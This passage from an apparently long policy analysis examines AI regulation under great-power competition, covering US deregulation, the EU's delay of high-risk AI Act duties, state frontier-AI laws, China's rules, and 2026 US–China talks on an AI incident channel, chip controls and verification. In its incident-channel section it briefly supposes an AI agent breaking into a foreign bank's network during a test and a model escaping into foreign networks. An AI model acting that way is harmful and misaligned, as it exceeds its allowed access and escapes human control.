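Xi's remark about the high ground dates from 2018, so Chinese leaders were using competitive language well before the current American administration. Abiri also quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen, who in the party newspaper *People's Daily* called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. However, China's targets for 2027 and 2030 are for how widely people and firms use AI, so it can meet them without building the most powerful model.

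A government can compete by spending money without weakening any rule. Of the plans in the table, only the American one makes deregulation a central method. Britain offers some evidence of a link between investment and regulation, since it has repeatedly put off a comprehensive AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill as they sought to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. This comes close to showing that competition leads governments to loosen their rules, but wanting to please Washington is a separate motive from wanting to attract companies.

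### Deregulation in Washington

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. A week later his AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not. Sacks was clearly citing competition with China as a reason to loosen American rules.

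The facts fit the competition explanation less well. China had had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Sacks was reacting to a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the Republican Party had already promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform. Biden also believed the United States was in a race. He said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, yet he had thought the country could compete with his order in place.

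The Action Plan went further. Its text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), states that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to keep its lead. It directed agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome laws, and review Federal Trade Commission investigations opened under Biden. Although the plan aimed to remove legal duties on companies, it also called for research on how to understand and control AI models, and for more government testing of them.

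Votes in Congress offer clearer evidence. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* recounts that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The argument from competition did not persuade almost any senator to keep the moratorium, although some may have cared more about the powers of the states than about AI.

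### The European delay

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best test of the claim, because the EU passed a strict law and then postponed its main part. The Act's high-risk systems include those used in biometric identification and job applications. Their providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

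According to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, duties on stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

#### The official reasons

The lawmakers' main reason, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For example, a company could not easily prove that its hiring software met the law if no standard explained how. This problem would have existed even if the United States and China had passed identical laws.

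The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) presented its proposed changes as part of a wider programme to strengthen Europe's competitiveness. That programme draws heavily on a September 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who warned that excessive regulation could hold back European companies "compared to other blocs". According to Built In's *Under US Pressure, the EU May Backpedal Its Toughest Tech Rules*, Draghi's report also noted that the United States had produced 70% of foundational AI models since 2017. Lawfare interpreted the omnibus as an effort to keep Europe from being left behind in the AI race.

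European leaders called for simpler regulation in October and November 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, which weakens the claim that Europe loosened its rules because America had. They were worried that American companies were ahead, but this was part of a more general worry about growth. The programme they launched also covers farming, chemicals and environmental reporting.

#### Whether the missing standards explain it

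The Commission first proposed to tie the new dates to the standards. The duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states dropped this link and made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date. If standards are ready in January 2027, the duties will still begin in December, rather than in July as they would have under the Commission's proposal.

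A fixed date is easier to plan for, so this change does not prove that the standards were an excuse. However, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the technology trade association CCIA Europe had asked for exactly these fixed dates. CCIA Europe's members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.

Late standards also do not explain the rest of the package. The Commission wanted to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, although that duty needed no technical standard. It hoped the amendments would save up to about €430 million a year, including about €223 million from dropping this duty and between €68 million and €204 million from the delay. Lawmakers eventually kept a weaker duty to support staff training. The Commission's reason for the proposal was the cost of compliance, which would be a reason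 to change the law with or without foreign competitors.

If the purpose was to catch up with the United States, the savings are tiny. Even the highest estimate is less than a thousandth of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Supporters could answer that the estimate covers paperwork but not products that companies never launch because of the law.

#### Which rules Europe kept

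The postponement did not cover the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which already applied. Those models include the ones at the centre of the contest between the United States and China. If Europe were sacrificing safety to win that contest, it would have loosened those duties first. Most companies that build such models are American, while many of the firms that put AI into machines, banks and hiring systems are European. The choice of which duties to delay therefore suggests an effort to help European firms use AI rather than a race to superintelligence.

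Lawmakers even added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Agence Europe connects the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. No government would expect to lose an important industry by banning these systems, so *L* was close to zero and the rule was easy to adopt.

#### Pressure and criticism

Companies and the American government had pushed for changes to the AI Act. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, objected to the law's broad definition of high risk. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) described "intense pressure" from large technology companies and Washington. European technology groups had also lobbied, according to Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025).

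American pressure was probably not decisive, because Europe did not change the laws that Washington disliked most. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* points out that the omnibus left alone the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which powerful American companies strongly oppose. The day before the Commission published its proposal, it opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act.

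Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) quotes a Commission official as insisting that "simplification is not deregulation". But Niestadt reports that the consumer organisation BEUC thought the changes went far beyond targeted amendments, and that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called them an unprecedented attack on digital rights. Joshua Franco of Amnesty International said people would have even less protection from harmful AI systems. The Commission had also skipped a formal impact assessment on the ground that the amendments were technical, so it was harder to check whether the benefits justified the delay.

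Small businesses gave perhaps the most useful evidence about *v*. In the Commission's consultation, they asked for guidance, support and simpler compliance more than for changes to the law. Many apparently thought they could accept the rules if someone explained how to follow them.

The missing standards would probably have caused some delay by themselves. Competition helps explain why lawmakers accepted the longest delay on offer and relaxed other duties at the same time. But nothing in the public record shows that they would have kept the original date if the United States had passed a similar law.

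### Rules that became stricter

Competition has not stopped American states from regulating AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

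These three states tightened their rules even though states compete for companies, jobs and tax revenue. One reason may be that a developer that wants customers in New York cannot escape the state's law by moving its offices, which makes *L* small. The duties are also fairly cheap to meet. Publishing a safety framework costs little compared with training a model, and none of the three laws sets a general limit on how capable a model may be.

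#### China's binding rules

China's rules are stricter than many American speeches about the race imply. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Baidu, one of the country's largest technology companies, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. The process later sped up, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

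Chinese officials softened the rules before adopting them. They dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its demand for a level of accuracy that developers could not realistically meet. Reuters described the final rules as far less onerous than the draft and reported that Beijing wanted to support the industry. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

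These changes are some evidence for the claim, but China made them in July 2023, when Washington was moving towards more regulation. Chinese officials may have wanted to get ahead of their rivals or just to help a young industry. They kept the controls on political content, which matter most to the party, even though those controls slowed companies down. The rules apply to products for the public, so a laboratory can train a dangerous model for its own use without going through this process.

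#### Washington's control over new models

The most surprising evidence comes from the Trump administration. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

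Washington took a leading company's best models off the market for 19 days, so it evidently accepts some delay when it sees a security risk. It may still be trying to win the AI race, since a state that wants to win also has reason to control who can use its best technology. The episode shows that competition can make a government stricter as well as more lenient.

### Does dropping rules buy a lead?

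Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up oversight to win the AI race and then regulate from a position of strength. He argues that this makes sense only if three things are true, and he thinks all three are false: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that coming first brings more security than hasty development destroys.

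#### How long a lead lasts

In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7%. On a mathematics test, the lead fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. It shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private investment that year, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri concludes that research papers, openly released models, theft and the movement of staff spread new capabilities within months.

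Supporters of light rules could reply that these tests exaggerate how fast China caught up. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores are close even if they differ on harder work. Supporters could also argue that even a short lead might be decisive in an intelligence explosion. Abiri's figures show that past leads were short, which is a good reason to doubt that deregulation would create a long one, but the next lead could still be different.

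The fast spread of technology is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If rivals can copy a model within months, they can also remove its safeguards, and a country's own rules will not protect it from that copy. Abiri accepts that national rules are not enough and also calls for international coordination.

#### How much rules slow developers

Abiri's evidence that good rules impose little burden comes mostly from other industries. In Britain, financial companies that tested products in a supervised "sandbox" received authorisation 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the regulator charge companies fees. Common standards for recording the origin of data let IBM clear outside data for use in 58% less time.

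The first two cases compare one kind of regulation with another. They show that a well-funded regulator with clear procedures is faster, but a company with no regulator would not have to wait at all. IBM was improving its own procedures. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors said clear rules would do most to help a market grow, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, rather than AI.

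He concedes that bad rules can be very expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. The example of ERNIE Bot, which he uses to show that China is not lawless, is also awkward for his argument, because its six-month wait is almost as long as the seven months that China has trailed the United States on one common estimate.

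The EU's experience supports a more modest version of his argument. European companies had trouble complying partly because the standards were late, and finishing the standards would fix that. How much a rule slows a developer depends on what it requires. A duty to publish a safety plan may take weeks of staff time, while a ban on training larger models could end a developer's lead.

#### Whether a faster country is a safer one

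Abiri's case is most convincing for dangers that a country can reduce alone. Labels that show where an image came from, or legal liability for platforms that ignore obvious fraud, can protect a country's citizens whatever its rivals do. He also argues for screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a novice with an AI adviser cannot easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. A government that drops these measures to save its companies money makes its own population easier to attack.

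A defender of light rules can accept all of this. The Action Plan combines deregulation with government testing and research, and one could add DNA screening without requiring a licence for every new model. Abiri would answer that companies have largely failed to keep voluntary promises, such as labelling AI-generated content, and that testing achieves little if officials cannot act on a bad result. After June 2026, the defender could reply that officials can act, at least when the Commerce Department finds a suitable legal power.

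Some people argue that regulation that slows the most advanced AI also slows research on controlling it, because safety researchers need to work with the best systems. Abiri replies with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused certain experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on safety precautions and then resumed work, without a reported accident since. Asilomar is a fair example of precautions that did not stop science, but it does little to reassure anyone whose main worry is a rival that ignores the rules, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

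### What is left to offer abroad

A government can loosen its AI rules without weakening its position in negotiations, because it can offer to adopt new ones, much as a country with high tariffs can offer to lower them. Keeping that promise is difficult because it requires laws that oblige companies to cooperate and officials who know how to examine an AI model.

The United States has shown that it can stop the release of a model within days, but it has not told other countries what standard a model must meet. The framework for early access is voluntary, and the administration refuses to release information about it, as The Information reported in November 2026. This would make it hard for a foreign government to match the US rule. The state laws are public, but the next governor or legislature can change them, and states cannot negotiate treaties.

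China could share its experience of registering hundreds of AI services, although it designed its system mainly to control what the public sees. The EU can point to its duties for general-purpose models, but on high-risk systems it will be asking other countries to consider an approach that its own companies do not have to follow until December 2027. It will have no results to show before then.

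## Talks between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026, and their governments made a few small agreements on AI while continuing to compete over it. They set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says the two leaders also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions. Neither country has yet accepted a limit on the AI systems it may build.

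### The first talks, 2023 and 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

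Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this understanding. It was easy to accept because it required no inspections and neither country had announced a plan to hand that decision to a machine. But a year later, neither supported the UN General Assembly's resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The two countries seem more willing to affirm such a principle with each other than through the UN.

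### Three meetings and two sets of accounts

The governments' accounts of the 2026 meetings differ in what they include about AI.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing**, 14 May | Nothing on AI | Nothing at first; five days later, an agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| **Washington**, 24 September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents; AI must stay under human control |
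| **Shenzhen**, 19 November | No global regulation; humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | Coordination on AI security risks; AI must stay under human control |

#### Beijing

After the Beijing summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed sales of aircraft and farm products and promises on rare earths. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi's sternest warning was about Taiwan. News of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI came out on 19 May, when a ministry spokesperson answered a question at a daily briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). If both governments left the dialogue out of their main announcements, they had probably not settled much about it.

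Both countries announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it. The White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". Xi's definition included "competition within proper limits". He did not say where the limits were, but China's complaints about American chip controls suggest that it considers those controls improper.

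In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning the AI dialogue. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. They had no special knowledge of American motives, and the United States still had far more computing power. But reactions like theirs give each government a reason to wait for the other to propose talks, because a rival may read an offer as a sign of weakness.

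#### Washington

On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said publicly that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to China's account of the private talks, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Trump was more cooperative than in his post, saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The account is weak evidence of Trump's views because it is a foreign government's report of a private conversation, but it does show what Beijing wanted people to hear.

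At the summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written on 25 September, noted that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House did not publish its fact sheet until late that night.

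China's one-page statement the next day confirmed both points. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Both governments have announced the incident channel in similar terms, so it is better established than most of what either has said about AI.

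The two governments agreed less clearly on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" the term and "attaches importance" to Trump's use of it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This wording politely avoids adopting the term. Trump uses it for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The new dialogue is therefore not limited to systems that greatly exceed human abilities, and an "SI incident" could involve a fairly ordinary model.

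#### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, before the third meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted their approaches. Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety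 Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said Trump had also called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism.

A bilateral agreement could satisfy both leaders, because Trump was rejecting rules for the whole world and Xi was asking for coordination between two countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the same distinction in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he supported dialogue with China but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

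### What an incident channel would do

An incident channel lets one government warn the other about an event involving AI, or ask about one, before either acts on a wrong guess. For example, an American company's AI agent might break into a Chinese bank's network during a badly designed test. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick message explaining the mistake could prevent retaliation.

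How much such a message helps depends on whether an attacker would send it too. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They think Washington would report 90% of accidents, and would falsely report 45% of deliberate attacks as accidents. Once they receive a message, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is

(0.3 × 0.45) / (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

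The message lowers their suspicion from 30% to 18%. If Washington were as likely to claim an accident after an attack as after a real accident, their estimate would stay at 30%. The most useful messages are therefore ones that an attacker could not easily fake, such as detailed technical records, but these are also the records a government would least like to show a rival.

Once a channel exists, failing to use it can make a government look guilty. In this example, if no message arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack rises to about 70%, because Washington would have reported most accidents. If Washington considers an event too minor to report but Beijing expects a report, the channel could make the misunderstanding worse.

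The two governments need to agree on what counts as an incident, but they have not published a definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to report or what notice each side would give. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but each government can decide for itself which incidents do. It is not clear whether "incident" would cover a criminal in one country using a model from the other, the theft of a dangerous model, or a laboratory that lost control of a system and then recovered it.

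The announcements also do not specify who would staff the channel. Bessent led the American effort to create it, but a finance ministry is not an obvious place to receive urgent warnings about a runaway AI system. The channel would need someone with the technical knowledge to judge whether a message was plausible, and someone with the authority to stop a military or cyber response.

Most serious AI incidents would probably begin inside companies, and officials can't warn the other government about an incident they don't know about. The New York and California laws give large developers at least three days to report an incident. Unless a company calls Washington sooner, the first warning could arrive days late, even over a government channel that works in minutes.

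The governments also have not said what happens after an alert. The recipient might have to reply within a certain time, help trace the cause, or hold off retaliating while the two sides talk. Without some such expectation, a government that reports a problem gives its rival information and may get nothing in return.

Governments will probably report incidents that the other side would notice anyway, such as a model escaping into foreign networks, which is hard to hide and dangerous to stay silent about. They have less reason to report a near miss inside a laboratory, because it is easy to hide and reporting it reveals a weakness. Yet the near miss might be the more valuable warning, because the other country could be about to make the same mistake.

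### The nuclear hotline

Berkowitz reported that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages between their leaders took many hours to arrive. It carried written text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think.

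| | Nuclear hotline | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed** | June 1963 | September 2026 |
| **Users** | The two heads of government | Not specified |
| **Equipment** | A telegraph cable, with radio as a backup | Not specified |
| **When to use it** | In an emergency, as each leader judged; a 1971 agreement added a duty to report certain nuclear incidents | For "SI incidents", which the governments have not defined |
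| **Limits on weapons or AI** | None | None |

The hotline agreement named the cities that the cable would pass through and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators then tested the line every hour. The United States and China have not yet publicly announced any such arrangements for the AI channel.

But the hotline's founders also left open when to use it. The two governments waited until 1971 to promise to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The line had already proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. The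 AI channel could also help in a crisis despite a vague definition, provided that somebody is on duty at both ends.

AI incidents would be harder to handle than nuclear ones in other ways. Governments owned nuclear weapons and usually knew where they were, but private companies build most advanced AI models, and anyone can download some of them. It may take weeks to find out who launched a cyberattack and whether AI was involved. AI incidents will probably also be much more common. If officials report every suspicious event, important warnings may get lost, which is another reason to define a threshold.

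An incident channel is also useless if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. In 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing has treated communication partly as something to withhold when it is angry, but an incident channel is most valuable when relations are worst. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular tests and low-level exchanges would help, because officials who already know each other can talk without waiting for a political decision.

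Both governments may want something more durable than friendly summits. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw signs of this in the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In a crisis, the memorandum between the armed forces could matter more than the AI channel, because soldiers would decide whether to shoot.

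### Did the leaders agree to keep humans in military decisions?

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The reported Chinese account does not confirm this. EconoTimes' summary includes Xi's general call to keep AI under human control, which he had made several times before, but nothing about military decisions. A short news summary can leave things out, and the leaders may have reached an understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish. Still, the only evidence for the agreement so far is one American official's statement, which is much weaker than the evidence for the 2024 nuclear understanding or the incident channel,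 which both governments announced.

Bessent's descriptions of it also differed in meaning. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that neither country should launch a major operation without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets, that would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation. It would probably violate the first, because the drones would be making military decisions alone.

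Either country would give up little by accepting the narrow version. No government wants a machine to start a war, and commanders could still use AI to find targets, plan attacks and guide weapons. The broad version would be a serious restraint, because waiting for a human to approve each decision could be fatal against an enemy that did not wait.

American diplomacy that month suggests the narrow version. The United States resisted negotiating a treaty at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and earlier in the year both countries had declined even the flexible A Coruña text. Neither government acted as if it were ready to keep a human in every military decision.

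Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That is roughly true of the decision to start a major operation, where both countries want to prevent an accident, but a rule that slowed down weapons in battle would involve competition.

### Chips and the limits of goodwill

The United States has been trying to slow China's AI development for as long as the two countries have been discussing AI risks. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export to China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the restrictions, partly because the American company Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that the original rules did not cover.

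The Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips, an effort he thought was "probably many years behind".

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Export licences are normally needed when a chip crosses a border, so renting left a gap in the controls. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to close it with a new rule. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU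 Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that estimate is right, the rule could slow a leading Chinese developer more than any AI agreement under discussion.

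For Washington, export controls have an advantage over a treaty because they slow China down without requiring its consent or limiting American companies. But Beijing can easily conclude that the United States wants only China to hold back. According to Asia Times, the consensus in China is that more controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The low demand for the H200 is consistent with that view. If China learns to make good enough chips, Washington will lose both its means of slowing China and a concession it could have offered in negotiations.

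#### Is a lead the best defence?

Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The argument has some merit, since a more capable model can help engineers find and repair flaws in their own country's networks before an attack.

However, a lead does not protect a country against accidents with its own models, or against flaws that AI finds faster than engineers can repair them. A model that finds flaws at home can also find them abroad, which is how a security dilemma starts. Chinese officials could use Bessent's argument to justify trying to overtake the United States.

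A larger American lead might also make an agreement on limits harder. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that is far behind gains more from racing than from pausing, even when its rival pauses, because it would probably lose an even contest. Export controls could push China into that position. The controls could also persuade Chinese leaders that they cannot catch up and should settle for a deal, but China's investment in its own chips is evidence against that so far.

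#### The talks continued anyway

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the chip rule. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told him that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Neither leader seems to have made the AI dialogue conditional on settling the dispute over chips.

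This is encouraging, but the arrangement depends heavily on two men and on a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in American politics could strain it. In early December, members of Congress were considering even stricter chip controls, according to The Washington Sun.

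### Why these topics came first

The subjects of the talks offer both countries a benefit and require little of either. Both would suffer from a war that started by mistake, whichever of them was ahead in AI. A message line costs almost nothing compared with an AI programme, and a country can warn its rival about accidents, discuss risks and keep a human in charge of major operations without delaying any of its models.

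There were also ordinary political reasons. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might want to start with a relatively easy subject, to show results and build trust. He was talking about farm trade, which he contrasted with the harder subjects of AI and chip controls, but the same reasoning applies within AI, where the easier issues come first.

A government that believed it was in a race could accept everything agreed so far. Bessent defended the military understanding and American technological supremacy in the same interview, and the two positions are consistent. The talks disprove the extreme view that racing states cannot cooperate at all, but they do not show that either country would slow down.

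Making a race safer might encourage racing. With the numbers used earlier for the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, a country gains 20 by racing against a restrained rival. If racing causes a shared harm of 22, a country does better to hold back when its rival does. If an incident channel cuts the harm to 18 by making an accidental war less likely, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Countries that would otherwise have held back would then get 42 each instead of 60. But if they would have raced anyway, the channel raises their payoffs from 38 to 42 each. Since neither country has agreed to hold back, the second case looks closer to the present one, and the channel is probably worth having.

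If the main obstacle is a lack of trust, small agreements are a sensible way to begin, but they build trust slowly. Suppose the United States thinks there is an even chance that China is a reliable partner, one that always keeps its promises. An unreliable partner would also keep an easy promise 90% of the time, because it would gain so little by breaking it. China would then have to keep seven such promises in a row before the United States was more than two-thirds sure that China was reliable, the level of confidence needed in the earlier trust game. If an unreliable partner would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice only 30% of the time, one kept promise of that kind would raise American confidence to 77%.

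The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would therefore be more informative than another statement about human control. A government that shares how it tests models for dangerous abilities has to reveal something about what it can detect and what it might miss. The trust explanation will look stronger if the two countries start exchanging methods regularly, and weaker if they drop the idea and keep issuing general statements.

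The third explanation, that states are fighting over whose rules prevail, helps explain why the talks are bilateral. Bilateral talks create no world body and give no one else a vote, so Washington can take part while rejecting global governance. China gets recognition as an equal AI power and can still promote the UN and its own World AI Cooperation Organization elsewhere. The incident channel has avoided the fight over rules because it has hardly any rules. That fight could return once officials have to define an incident, especially if one side wants the definition to include cyberattacks carried out with the other's models.

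Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main business left over from Shenzhen is trade, including the tariff cuts and the future of the truce, according to AsiaOne. Stan reported that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami will probably come from talks between the two governments, not the G20's declaration. The two governments could name the offices that will run the incident channel and set a date for its first test, a modest step that neither leader has an obvious reason to refuse.

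## Whether an agreement could be checked and enforced

The agreement Trump and Xi reached in 2026 needs no inspectors, because neither country gains much by breaking it. But under a limit on AI development, a state that secretly continued while its rival held back might win the AI race, so each would want to know how soon it could catch the other cheating.

Whether an agreement could be checked and enforced matters to all three explanations. If states can detect cheating quickly, they can hold each other to restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, and a refusal to negotiate probably has some other cause, such as a dispute over terms. If cheating can stay hidden for years, the leading states may be trapped in a race even if they sincerely want to stop.

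### How soon cheating has to show

Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which a state gets 3 a round if both hold back, 5 if it cheats while the other holds back, and 1 once both race. Suppose the rival needs *k* rounds to notice the cheating and then races for good. The cheater gets 5 for *k* rounds and 1 ever after. With a weight of *d* on each next round, that is worth

[5(1 − *d*^*k*) + *d*^*k*] / (1 − *d*),

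while steady cooperation is worth 3 / (1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*^*k*, which means *d*^*k* ≥ ½.

| Rounds before the rival notices | Lowest *d* at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.71 |
| **4** | 0.84 |
| **12** | 0.94 |

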